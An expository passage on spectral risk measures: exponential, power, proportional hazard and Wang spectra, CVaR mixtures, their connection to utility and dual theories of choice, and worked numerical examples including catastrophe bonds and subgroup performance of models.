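The weight at p = 1 is exp(k) times the weight at p = 0, or about 148 times for k = 5. With five equally likely losses and k = 5, each rank has e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of the rank below it. The weights are 0.012, 0.032, 0.086, 0.234 and 0.636, so option A scores 9.82 and option B 4.96. The loss of 0, 1, 2, 8.5 or 8.5, which has the same CVaR at 0.6 as A, scores 7.60.

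As k approaches 0, exp(kp) approaches 1 at every level p and so does k/(exp(k) − 1), so the measure approaches the mean. The total weight below any level t < 1 is (exp(kt) − 1)/(exp(k) − 1), which shrinks to zero as k grows. The weight therefore concentrates on the largest losses, and the measure approaches the largest possible loss, or infinity if losses have no upper bound.

In the first limit, k = 0, the user gives every rank the same weight and so has no reason to penalize volatility. Dowd and colleagues call this limit "rather strange" because they expect a sensible risk measure always to respond to volatility. Small values of k are also close to neutral in practice. The highest weight is k/(1 − exp(−k)), which is below 1.3 when k is below about 0.55. If investors charge 30% above the expected payout, an insurer with k in that range should never issue a catastrophe bond.

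Dowd and Cotter computed the measure for a standard normal loss, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.0816 for k = 5 and 1.9549 for k = 25. For any other normal loss, the measure is the mean plus that many standard deviations. CVaR gives the same two values at confidence levels of about 66% and 94%, but only for normal losses. The later paper by Dowd and colleagues gives 1.080 and 1.945 because its numerical grid is a thousand times coarser.

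### Powers of the rank

For the spectrum φ(p) = r·p^(r−1), with r at least 1, the spectral risk is the expected worst of r independent losses. The worst loss is at most x only if all r losses are, which has probability F(x)^r. In terms of ranks, the highest of r independent uniform random levels is at most p with probability p^r, and the derivative of p^r is the spectrum r·p^(r−1). The formula also works when r is not a whole number. Moghimi and Ku call this family dual power.

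At r = 2, the spectrum is the straight line 2p. An identity in Siburg's paper then gives

ρ(L) = E[L] + ½·E|L − L′|,

where L′ is an independent copy of L. The expected gap between two draws, E|L − L′|, is Gini's mean difference, a standard measure of spread. It is 4.8 for option A, and 4 + 2.4 gives the earlier score of 6.40.

The proportional hazard spectrum is φ(p) = r(1 − p)^(r−1), with r between 0 and 1. Its distortion function is g(u) = u^r, so r = 1/2 turns a 1% chance of exceeding some amount into a 10% chance. Smaller values of r make the measure more cautious. The weight grows without bound as p approaches 1, which makes the measure very sensitive to the far tail.

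Medina and Wei's data on severe storms in the United States show how sensitive the proportional hazard measure is to the tail of the loss distribution. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to annual losses from 1980 to 2024, with a mean of about $11.9 billion. For this distribution, CVaR at 95% is about $68 billion, and the proportional hazard measure with r = 1/3 is about $197 billion. This measure integrates the cube root of the probability of exceeding x. The fitted probability falls roughly as x^(−3.44), so its cube root falls as x^(−1.15), only just fast enough for a finite integral. With an exponent of 3 or less, the measure would be infinite. A bond covering a $23.7 billion layer of losses, with the layer's starting point chosen to be best for each measure, reduced the CVaR of the insurer's net loss by 37% but the proportional hazard measure by only 4%. About $174 billion of the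 $197 billion comes from the part of the loss above the layer, which the bond does not cover.

### Wang's spectrum

Shaun Wang proposed a different distortion in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*. It converts the probability of exceeding a loss into a position on the standard normal scale, moves it by a fixed amount λ, and converts it back:

g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ),

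where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The spectrum is the slope of g at 1 − p. Write z = Φ⁻¹(u), and recall that the normal density is proportional to exp(−z²/2). By the chain rule, the slope is the density at z + λ divided by the density at z:

g′(u) = exp(−(z + λ)²/2 + z²/2) = exp(−λz − λ²/2).

At u = 1 − p, z equals −Φ⁻¹(p), and so

φ(p) = exp(λΦ⁻¹(p) − λ²/2).

The signs in the exponent are easy to get wrong, partly because Wang uses opposite signs of λ for assets and liabilities. Two checks catch most mistakes. First, for losses and a positive λ, φ must rise with p, so λΦ⁻¹(p) needs a plus sign. Second, the total weight must be one. If U is uniform on (0, 1), Z = Φ⁻¹(U) is standard normal and the average of exp(λZ) is exp(λ²/2), which the −λ²/2 term cancels. At λ = 1, omitting that term would multiply every score by about 1.65, and giving it a plus sign would multiply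 every score by about 2.72.

For a normal loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the spectral risk is μ + λσ, so λ is the number of standard deviations added to the mean. This follows because the loss has quantile function μ + σΦ⁻¹(p), and weighting a standard normal variable Z by exp(λZ − λ²/2) shifts its mean from 0 to λ. If the logarithm of the loss is normal with standard deviation s, the same shift multiplies the expected loss by exp(λs).

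### Mixtures of CVaRs

A user who cares about the tail but does not want to ignore the other cases can take a weighted average of the two measures: ωE[L] + (1 − ω)CVaR_β(L). This is also a spectral measure, with φ equal to ω up to β and ω + (1 − ω)/(1 − β) above it. With ω = 0.5 and β = 0.5, option A scores 5.6 and option B scores 4.8.

Allowing more than two levels gives every spectrum, by the layer formula from the proof of Acerbi's theorem. For a smooth φ, that formula puts a weight of φ(0) on the mean and spreads the rest over the other levels β with density (1 − β)φ′(β). Integration by parts confirms that these weights total one:

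φ(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − β)φ′(β) dβ = ∫₀¹ φ(β) dβ = 1.

A jump in φ at β gives the CVaR at level β a weight of (1 − β) times the jump's height. *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization* (Pichler, 2018) also shows how to recover the spectrum from a mixture: φ(p) is the total, over all levels α up to p, of the mixture weight at α divided by 1 − α. For example, an equal mixture of all CVaRs has the spectrum −ln(1 − p).

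The mixture makes k easier to interpret. For k = 5, the exponential spectrum puts only 3.4% of the mixture's weight on the mean. The density over the other levels is highest at β = 1 − 1/k, which is 80% for k = 5 and 96% for k = 25. The mixture also extends the minimisation formula, since each CVaR has its own best reserve. Pichler notes that the optimiser must choose a whole function of reserves, whereas CVaR needs only one number. A spectrum with a few steps needs only one reserve per step.

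### The two options under each family

| Spectrum | Parameter | Score of A | Score of B | B is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | 4 | 4.6 | never |
| CVaR | β = 0.5 | 7.2 | 5 | β > 0.15 |
| Exponential | k = 5 | 9.82 | 4.96 | k > 0.54 |
| Dual power | r = 2 | 6.40 | 4.84 | r > 1.24 |
| Proportional hazard | r = 0.5 | 7.22 | 4.77 | r < 0.87 |
| Wang | λ = 1 | 8.83 | 4.89 | λ > 0.15 |
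| Mean-CVaR, β = 0.5 | ω = 0.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 | ω < 0.79 |

For β up to 0.2, CVaR leaves out only losses of 0 for A and losses of 4 for B. A's CVaR is therefore 4/(1 − β) and B's is (4.6 − 4β)/(1 − β). The two are equal at β = 0.15, which is the CVaR threshold.

B ranks ahead of A under every family well before the family's parameter reaches the value in the second column, so the choice of family hardly matters for this decision. It matters much more for the size of a reserve, since the scores for A range from 5.6 to 9.82 even without extreme parameters.

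### Weighting by rank and weighting by size

The exponential spectrum applies an exponential to the rank of a loss, while the entropic risk measure, log(E[exp(γL)])/γ, applies one to the loss itself. The two are easy to confuse because both contain an exponential and a single parameter.

If option A's worst loss falls from 14 to 5, it is still the worst of the five, so the exponential spectrum with k = 5 still gives it a weight of 0.636. In the entropic measure, the worst loss's share of E[exp(γL)] acts as a weight. With γ = 1, this share falls from above 0.9999 to 0.83.

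The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so changing units can reverse its ranking of A and B. With losses in thousands of dollars and γ = 0.02, the entropic risk is 4.27 for A and 4.60 for B, so A is better. If the same losses are recorded in hundreds of dollars, every number is ten times larger. With γ still at 0.02, the risks become 74.0 and 46.2, and B is better. Because γ is measured per unit of money, the user must divide it by ten to keep the original ranking. The exponential spectrum's parameter k is a pure number, so the spectrum ranks A and B the same way in any currency.

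The entropic risk of the sum of two independent losses equals the sum of their separate risks, because the expectation of the product of their exponentials is the product of the expectations. Spectral risk measures are instead additive for comonotone losses. For a normal loss, the entropic measure adds γσ²/2 to the mean, while a spectral measure adds a fixed multiple of σ.

### Deriving a spectrum from a utility function

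None of these families includes a rule for choosing its parameter. Economists can already measure a person's aversion to risk, usually with a utility function, so it would be convenient to derive φ from that function. Acerbi matched each investor's attitude to risk with a coherent measure but did not connect the spectrum to utility.

Dowd and Cotter based a spectrum on exponential utility, U(x) = −exp(−ax), where x is a gain. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion for this utility, −U″/U′, equals a at every level of wealth. They gave the spectrum the same form, φ(p) = C·exp(−a(1 − p)), and chose C so that the total weight was one. This is the exponential spectrum with k = a, and they interpreted k as the user's absolute risk aversion.

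The k of an exponential spectrum can't be set equal to a person's coefficient of absolute risk aversion, because that coefficient, like γ, is measured per unit of money. A coefficient of 0.02 per thousand dollars is 0.00002 per dollar, so the same person would have two different values of k. The two parameters can be matched for a single loss. If a loss is uniform over a range of width w and the person's coefficient is a, an extra dollar of loss at level p causes marginal disutility proportional to exp(awp), which matches an exponential spectrum with k = aw. But a loss with twice the range would need twice the k, so no single spectrum represents the person's attitude to all losses.

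Dowd and colleagues, including both of the original proposers, later applied the same method to power utility and got results they found bizarre. For a coefficient of relative risk aversion γ below 1, they obtained φ(p) = γ(1 − p)^(γ−1), the proportional hazard spectrum. In their calculations, the risk started at zero, rose with γ, and then fell back to the mean as γ approached 1. They concluded that such properties seriously undermined spectral measures based on power utility. They also raised the general objection that adding a large enough constant to a loss could change whether its spectral risk rises or falls with risk aversion.

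*Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures* (Wächter and Mazzoni, 2010) showed that the general objection is mistaken. Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to its spectral risk for every value of the parameter, so it doesn't affect how fast the risk changes with the parameter. For the exponential family, the risk never falls as k rises, because a larger k moves weight from lower-ranked losses to higher-ranked ones, which are at least as large.

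They also found an error in the curve for power utility. For a loss uniform between 0 and 1, the exact risk is 1/(1 + γ), which falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as γ rises from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.1 it is 0.909, but Dowd and colleagues printed 0.514. The error probably came from their grid of 10,000 slices. At γ = 0.1 the top slice alone carries about 40% of the weight, and missing it would account for nearly all of the difference. The correct curve is still odd, because a larger γ means more risk aversion in the utility function but less in the spectrum. This results from how Dowd and colleagues matched the two formulas, not from a flaw in spectral measures.

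Sriboonchitta, Nguyen and Kreinovich tried a less arbitrary method for deriving a spectrum from a utility function, based on two ways of estimating the centre of a distribution in robust statistics. Wächter and Mazzoni applied it to exponential utility with a coefficient of 1. In terms of losses, the resulting spectrum is φ(p) = −ln(1 − p), the equal mixture of all CVaRs. If the method worked, the spectral risk would equal the smallest payment that makes the loss acceptable under the utility function, which for this utility is the entropic risk. But for a loss distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the spectral risk is 0.75 and the entropic risk is 0.54. For a uniform loss between 0 and 100, they are 75 and 95.4.

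No other method can succeed for all losses. To see why, suppose a utility function ranked every pair of losses in the same order as some spectral measure.

1. Adding the same amount to both losses never changes their order under a spectral measure. Only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.
2. Multiplying both losses by the same positive number never changes their order either. This excludes exponential utility, as the change from thousands to hundreds of dollars illustrated.
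3. The utility function must therefore be linear, and the spectral measure must be the expected loss.

Wächter and Mazzoni therefore turned to Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which a person distorts the probabilities of outcomes but leaves the outcomes unchanged. A distortion of the right curvature is the integral of a spectrum, so every spectral measure matches a risk-averse preference in Yaari's theory. In a 2013 version of their work, they proposed a general way to build a risk measure that gives the same ranking as a given utility function. *Consistent modeling of risk averse behavior with spectral risk measures: Wächter/Mazzoni revisited* replies that this general procedure does not yield a spectral measure, and that general consistency between the two decision rules is impossible.

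Yaari's theory also includes a local measure of risk aversion, which Wächter and Mazzoni apply to spectra. For losses, it is φ′(p)/φ(p), the proportional rate at which the weight grows with p. For the exponential spectrum, this rate equals k at every level. The parameter k therefore measures risk aversion, as Dowd and Cotter wanted, but on the scale of ranks.

Brandtner and Kürsten (2015), in *Decision making with Expected Shortfall and spectral risk measures*, found that this coefficient does not reliably show who is more risk-averse. According to an earlier version, *Decision making with Conditional Value-at-Risk and spectral risk measures*, a person with a higher coefficient may pay less for insurance. Jumps in φ can cause this. The mean-CVaR mixture with ω = β = 0.5 has a coefficient of zero everywhere except at its jump, while the exponential spectrum with k = 0.1 has a coefficient of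 0.1. Yet a user of the mixture would pay 5.6 to get rid of option A, and a user of the exponential spectrum only about 4.12. Brandtner and Kürsten recommend comparing the integrals of the two spectra instead. If one spectrum has less total weight below every level, its user will pay at least as much as the other's user to get rid of a loss.

Even this comparison assumes that the insurance removes all of the person's risk. Suppose someone faces losses of 0, 0, 100 or 100 with equal probability, and a further gamble changes the first two to −10 and 10. The price they would pay to remove only the gamble depends on the spectrum as follows:

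| Spectrum | Price |
|---|---|
| CVaR, β = 0.25 | 3.33 |
| CVaR, β = 0.5 | 0 |
| Exponential, k = 2 | 0.66 |
| Exponential, k = 10 | 0.06 |

In both families, the more cautious user pays less, because the gamble affects only the good cases, to which that user gives little weight. Brandtner and Kürsten prove that this kind of aversion, known as Ross risk aversion, cannot completely order CVaR, exponential and power spectra. The problem disappears if the risks are jointly normal, because every spectral measure then adds a fixed multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss.

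Utility functions and spectra still give the same answer to some questions. Medina and Wei prove that, under any convex disutility function and any spectral measure, the best catastrophe bond pays nothing below a threshold, then covers each further dollar of loss until the bond's money runs out. But the best threshold for the storm data was $12.6 billion when they minimised the expected square of the insurer's net loss (counting only positive losses), $14.7 billion under the proportional hazard spectrum, and $20.0 billion under CVaR at 95%.

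## Why a rising spectrum emphasises the worst losses, and by how much

The best threshold for the catastrophe bond depended on the criterion because each criterion emphasises the worst years to a different degree. For spectral measures, a covariance gives the size of that emphasis.

### A covariance between weight and loss

Let U be uniform between 0 and 1. Then q(U) has the same distribution as L, and the spectral risk is the mean of φ(U)q(U). The weight φ(U) has a mean of 1 and q(U) has a mean of E[L]. A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, so

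ρ(L) − E[L] = Cov(φ(U), q(U)).

This excess is never negative. If V is a second, independent draw of the level, then φ(U) − φ(V) and q(U) − q(V) never have opposite signs, because neither φ nor q falls as the level rises. Their product is therefore never negative, and neither is its mean, which is twice the covariance. The covariance is zero only if the spectrum is constant or the loss is certain, because otherwise a level near 0 and a level near 1 differ in both weight and loss.

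For option A with φ(p) = 2p, the calculation is:

| Loss | Loss minus its mean | Average φ on the tread | φ minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 14 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

The products have a mean of 2.4, which is the difference between A's score of 6.40 and its expected loss of 4. Two thirds of this difference comes from the worst outcome. The loss of 3 slightly reduces the difference because it is below the expected loss but has an above-average weight.

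If the loss has a continuous distribution, F(L) is uniform and can replace U. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) uses this to write the spectral risk as E[L·φ(F(L))]. The formula fails for distributions with jumps. For option A it gives 7.2 instead of 6.40, because F(L) is the rank at the top of each tread, which makes the weights average 1.2 instead of 1.

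The identity also limits how far a spectral measure can exceed the mean. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so the excess is at most the standard deviation of φ(U) times that of the loss, whatever the distribution. The standard deviation of φ(U) is 0.58 for φ(p) = 2p, 1.24 for the exponential spectrum with k = 5, 1.31 for Wang's spectrum with λ = 1, and 4.36 for CVaR at 95%. Option A has a standard deviation of 5.10, so its exponential score of 9.82 is close to the maximum possible, 10.3.

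### The highest expected loss over a set of probabilities

A spectral risk is the highest expected loss over a set of altered probabilities, as the 120 assignments of option A's weights illustrated. For example, if losses of 0, 3 and 9 are equally likely, φ(p) = 2p gives them weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9.

Start with the weights in the wrong order, so that the loss of 0 gets 5/9, the loss of 3 gets 3/9 and the loss of 9 gets 1/9. The expected loss is then 2. Whenever a smaller loss has a larger weight than a bigger loss, exchanging the two weights raises the expectation by the difference in weights times the difference in losses:

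| Weight on 0 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 9 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 2.00 |
| 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 2.67 |
| 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 5.33 |
| 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 6.00 |

Exchanges of this kind can turn any of the six orders into the last row without lowering the expected loss at any step. The last row's expected loss, which is the spectral risk, is therefore the highest of the six. This is the rearrangement inequality. Mixing several orders gives an average of their expected losses, which cannot exceed the highest one. An equal mixture of all six gives each loss a weight of 1/3, so the set also includes the original probabilities.

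The same argument works for n losses, where the set consists of all permutations of the weights σ₁ to σₙ and all mixtures of them. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, build a training method on this form. Pichler extends it to arbitrary losses. His condition on the altered probabilities amounts to a cap on every event: an event with probability ε may receive a weight of at most

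g(ε) = ∫ φ(p) dp, taken from 1 − ε to 1,

which is the total weight of the spectrum on the worst ε of cases. The function g is the distortion function that Wang's insurer applied to the probability of exceeding a loss. In the example, g(1/3) = 5/9 and g(2/3) = 8/9, so no single loss may receive more than 5/9 and no two losses together more than 8/9.

### Subgroups

For CVaR, the cap is that no outcome may receive more than 1/(1 − β) times its original probability. The mean loss of a subgroup with share s is the expected loss after multiplying its members' probabilities by 1/s and everyone else's by 0. This reweighting is within the cap if s is at least 1 − β, so the CVaR at level β is at least as high as the mean loss of every subgroup that large, including subgroups that nobody has thought to define. If option A describes five sites, its CVaR of 8.5 at β = 0.6 means that no group of two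 or more sites has an average loss above 8.5.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the stronger result that CVaR equals the highest such mean, which requires subgroups that can include any fraction of the cases. At β = 0.5, option A has a CVaR of 7.2, which is the mean of its worst two and a half sites. A group with at least half of the five sites needs three whole sites, and the worst three average only 6.33. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that CVaR is the largest value the worst group mean can take when the underlying cases may be divided more finely.

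Other spectra give a similar guarantee if losses are never negative. The worst fraction s of cases receives total weight g(s), and the weight rises with the loss within that fraction, so the spectral risk is at least g(s) times the fraction's average loss. For the exponential spectrum with k = 5, g(0.2) = 0.636, so no fifth of the cases can have an average loss above 1.57 times the spectral risk.

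Li and colleagues applied the CVaR version to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. Using data on 4,788 patients, they estimated the mean squared error for patients with given characteristics and then took the CVaR of those means. They compared four models, from linear regression to random forests. For the worst 5% of patients, the error was up to six times the average, compared with a cap of 20 times. The linear model did about as well as the others at every subgroup size, so its simplicity did not measurably increase the error for the worst-served patients.

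The CVaR of group means differs from the CVaR of individual losses. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on a tenth of all patients, an error counts as a loss of 1, and the patients belong to ten groups of equal size. The errors might occur equally often in every group, or one group might suffer all of them. The 90% CVaR of the individual losses is 1 in both cases, but the 90% CVaR of the group means is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses individual losses so that a low risk for one kind of case cannot compensate for a high risk for another. A user worried about systematic neglect of one group needs the group means as well.

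Without group labels, only the individual losses are available. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that the CVaR of these losses still bounds the loss of the worst group if 1 − β is close to the smallest group's share. The bound can be loose. In the example with evenly distributed errors, every group has a mean loss of 0.1, but the bound is 1.

### Less spread at the same mean

The choice of spectrum does not matter for some comparisons. Suppose an insurer offers someone facing option A a policy that costs 1 in every case and pays 5 if the loss is 14. The price is fair because 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the expected loss remains 4. The five losses become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

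| Outcomes included | Total loss under A | Total loss with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst one | 14 | 10 |
| Worst two | 17 | 14 |
| Worst three | 19 | 17 |
| Worst four | 20 | 19 |
| All five | 20 | 20 |

Dividing each total by the number of outcomes in it gives the CVaRs at 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0. The policy lowers the CVaR at every level above 0; the CVaR at 0 is the mean. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs, so every spectral measure except the mean falls. With φ(p) = 2p the score drops from 6.40 to 5.60, and with the exponential spectrum at k = 5 it drops from 9.82 to 7.63. But the policy raises value-at-risk at the 75% level from 3 to 4.

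Economists call the reverse change, from the insured losses back to A, a mean-preserving spread. Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, gives several equivalent tests for it. One compares the totals in the table. Another requires the riskier loss to have the same distribution as the safer loss plus noise that has a mean of zero at every value of the safer loss. If the two losses pass these tests, the safer one is lower in the convex order. *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) lists distortion measures with a concave g, which include all spectral measures, among those that never assign the safer loss a higher risk than the riskier one. Replacing individual losses with group means also removes noise of this kind, so the CVaR of the group means never exceeds the CVaR of the individual losses.

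If the means differ, the corresponding relation is the increasing convex order. A loss L₁ is lower than L₂ in this order if E[f(L₁)] ≤ E[f(L₂)] for every non-decreasing convex function f. Guéant notes that this is equivalent to the CVaR of L₁ being no higher than the CVaR of L₂ at every level. Every CVaR is a spectral measure and all other spectral measures are mixtures of CVaRs, so L₁ is no riskier than L₂ under every spectral measure exactly when it is lower in the increasing convex order.

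Each function f can also serve as a risk-averse person's disutility, so everyone who minimises the expected value of such a disutility agrees about the same pairs of losses. The two approaches differ only over pairs that the order does not rank. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) identifies the order as the loss version of second-order stochastic dominance, a standard relation in the theory of choice under risk.

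The order does not rank options A and B against each other. B's running totals, from the worst outcome up, are 5, 10, 15, 19 and 23, which are lower than A's for the worst one to four outcomes but higher for all five together. The ranking therefore depends on the spectrum, which is why nearly every family had a parameter value at which B overtook A.

### The weight of rare events

The cap g(ε) also measures how strongly a spectrum can emphasise a rare event. An event with probability ε receives this maximum weight if it consists of the worst cases. Since φ never exceeds φ(1), g(ε) is at most εφ(1). The table gives g(ε)/ε, the factor by which each spectrum multiplies the probability of the worst cases.

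| Spectrum | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| φ(p) = 2p | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential, k = 5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Exponential, k = 25 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| CVaR at 99% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wang, λ = 1 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 87 |
| Proportional hazard, r = 0.5 | 10 | 31.6 | 1,000 |

For a bounded spectrum, the factor stops growing once the event is rare enough. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 and no loss otherwise. The expected loss is 1. The exponential spectrum with k = 5 gives a risk of 5, and CVaR at 99% gives 100. A maximin rule, which judges an option only by its worst possible outcome, would give 1,000,000. If a safeguard against this loss costs 10, someone using the exponential spectrum should refuse it, even though that spectrum weights the worst case about 148 times as heavily as the best. Someone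 using CVaR should buy it. If the probability were one in a billion, the CVaR would be 0.1, so the CVaR user should refuse it too.

The unbounded spectra in the last two rows multiply probabilities by ever larger factors as events become rarer. They still differ from maximin because the weight g(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does.

Raising the level of CVaR gives more weight to rare events, until the comparison between losses depends entirely on the part of the distribution with the fewest observations. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed losses, the option with the lowest CVaR at extreme enough levels is the one whose tail probabilities fall fastest. Suppose one loss exceeds x with probability (3/x)³ for x above 3, and another exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1. The first has a mean of 4.5 and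 the second a mean of 2. At 95%, their CVaRs are 12.2 and 8.9, so the second is better. The order reverses at about 99.2%, and at 99.9% the CVaRs are 45 and 63. At still higher levels, the first would have the lower CVaR even if all its losses were a thousand times larger.

A rare event's contribution depends on its size as well as its weight, so bounding the weight does not bound the contribution. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, consider a loss that takes a value κ with probability ε and otherwise follows its old distribution. A coherent spectral risk is then at least (1 − ε)ρ(L) + εκ. However small ε is, this lower bound grows without limit as κ increases. A spectral measure therefore limits the weight on a rare catastrophe relative to its probability, but still counts further harm however large the loss already is.

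For losses that are never negative, the same bound on the weights gives

E[L] ≤ ρ(L) ≤ φ(1)·E[L].

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) states the version for CVaR, where φ(1) = 1/(1 − β). Bäuerle and Glauner use the left-hand inequality to show that if a loss has an infinite mean, every spectral measure of it is also infinite. Anyone who objects to expected loss because it is infinite for the St Petersburg loss therefore has the same objection to every spectral measure.

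The result is different if the St Petersburg game pays prizes, because the unlimited amounts then fall in the best cases, where the weights are low. With φ(p) = 2p, the game is worth the expected value of the smaller prize from two independent plays. The smaller prize is always at least 2, and is at least 4 with probability 1/4, at least 8 with probability 1/16, and so on, so its mean is 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 3. A user of this spectrum would pay at most 3 to play, while a user of expected loss would pay any finite price. Under the exponential spectrum, the game's value remains infinite because the weight at p = 0 is small but positive.

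### Rank, size and the cases below the threshold

Because the weights depend only on rank, an extra unit on the worst loss always adds the same amount to the score. Under the exponential spectrum with k = 5, raising A's worst loss from 14 to 15 adds 0.636, and so does raising it from 1,000,014 to 1,000,015. If a firm fails once its losses pass 20, the spectrum does not account for this, so the firm has to add the cost of failure to any loss above 20 before ranking the outcomes.

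CVaR gives zero weight to cases below its threshold, so it can stay the same even when the expected loss rises a lot. Suppose A's losses of 0, 1 and 2 all rise to 3. The expected loss rises from 4 to 5.2, but the CVaR at 60% remains 8.5. Someone who minimises only this CVaR has no reason to prevent the increase, even if doing so is free. For investors who want to distinguish such cases, Acerbi suggested a spectrum that is positive everywhere. But a positive weight can still be very small. Under the exponential spectrum with k = 5, the score rises by only 0.18, from 9.82 to 10.00, which is less than a sixth of the increase in the expected loss.

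### Cases missing from the distribution

The altered probabilities only reweight the same cases. An event with probability zero has a cap of g(0) = 0, so it receives no weight under any spectrum. If the list of outcomes for option A omits an earthquake that would cause a loss of 100, every spectral measure gives the same score as if earthquakes were impossible. A maximin rule also ignores the earthquake, since the worst outcome on the list is still 14. Mehta and Roulet's 2023 paper accordingly classifies this protection as a special case of robustness to subpopulation shift, in which the training examples stay the same and only their weights change.

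Emphasising bad cases may still help with new ones, but this has to be tested. Li and colleagues tested four image classifiers that identify land use from satellite photographs. On images taken up to 2013, all four had an accuracy of about 60%, and a model called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, 2.44. The worst-subgroup measure ranked CLIP WiSE-FT best, although its average loss was 2.78. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT had a loss of 2.84, against 2.94 for DenseNet IRM. The gap was much larger for African images, at 3.08 against 4.46. The worst-subgroup measure had thus identified the better model from the earlier images alone. The theorem about subgroups did not guarantee this, because the later images were not a new mix of the old ones. A comparison of four models on one dataset is also limited evidence that it would happen again.

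A user who wants a guarantee beyond the given distribution has to specify which other distributions are possible. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) studies the highest spectral risk over such a set, which it notes may be infinite if the restrictions on the set are too weak. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the covariance identity shows that the highest possible spectral risk is the mean plus the product of the standard deviations of the loss and φ(U). For A's mean and standard deviation and the exponential spectrum with k = 5, this is the earlier limit of 10.3. The distribution that reaches it has losses of up to 20.6, well above any on A's list. If only the mean were known and losses could be negative, there would be no finite limit, because the spread could be arbitrarily large.

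## Is it rational to weight outcomes by their rank?

Acerbi regarded every spectrum that meets his three conditions as a "perfectly legitimate attitude toward risk". Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, only the constant spectrum is rational. People may value outcomes however they like, but they must weight those values by their probabilities when averaging them. A defender of spectral measures therefore has to explain why a rational person may give an outcome more weight than its probability just because the other outcomes are better. Much of the literature on this question concerns prizes, which are negative losses, so the worst cases are the smallest prizes.

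### Two sources of caution

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who both prefer a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory explains both preferences the same way, by saying that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

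This explanation may do no harm for a single choice, even if it misdescribes Bob, but the same utility curve also has to fit his other choices. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as wealth grows, expected utility theory implies that this person would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. The curve has to bend noticeably over $100 to explain the first refusal, and those bends compound over thousands of dollars.

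*The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) offers a theory that fits Bob. It counts money at face value and represents his caution with a rising spectrum. With φ(p) = 2p, Bob values the coin toss at $25. He turns down Rabin's small bet, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning more than $3,000.

John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, published in 1982, has room for both Alice's reason and Bob's. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility uses the same formula, but takes the probabilities to be the person's own degrees of belief, and Buchak defends it as a theory of rational choice. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. The value of the gamble is

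u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where u is the utility function and r, the risk function, rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r is convex, the improvements count for less than their probabilities.

Buchak's usual example of a risk function is r(p) = p². With linear utility, this is equivalent to the spectrum φ(p) = 2p, because under both a gamble is worth the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it. In general φ(p) = r′(p), so a convex risk function gives a rising spectrum. If utility is curved, the person applies the spectrum to losses of utility, and doubling a sum of money no longer doubles its score.

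### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory rests on the independence axiom. If someone finds loss L at least as good as loss M, the axiom requires them to find a probability mixture of L with any third loss N at least as good as the same mixture of M with N. In terms of distribution functions, λF_L + (1 − λ)F_N must be at least as good as λF_M + (1 − λ)F_N for every λ between 0 and 1. The argument for the axiom is that a mixture works like a preliminary coin toss. If the toss leads to N, the choice between L and M makes no difference; otherwise, the person faces the original choice.

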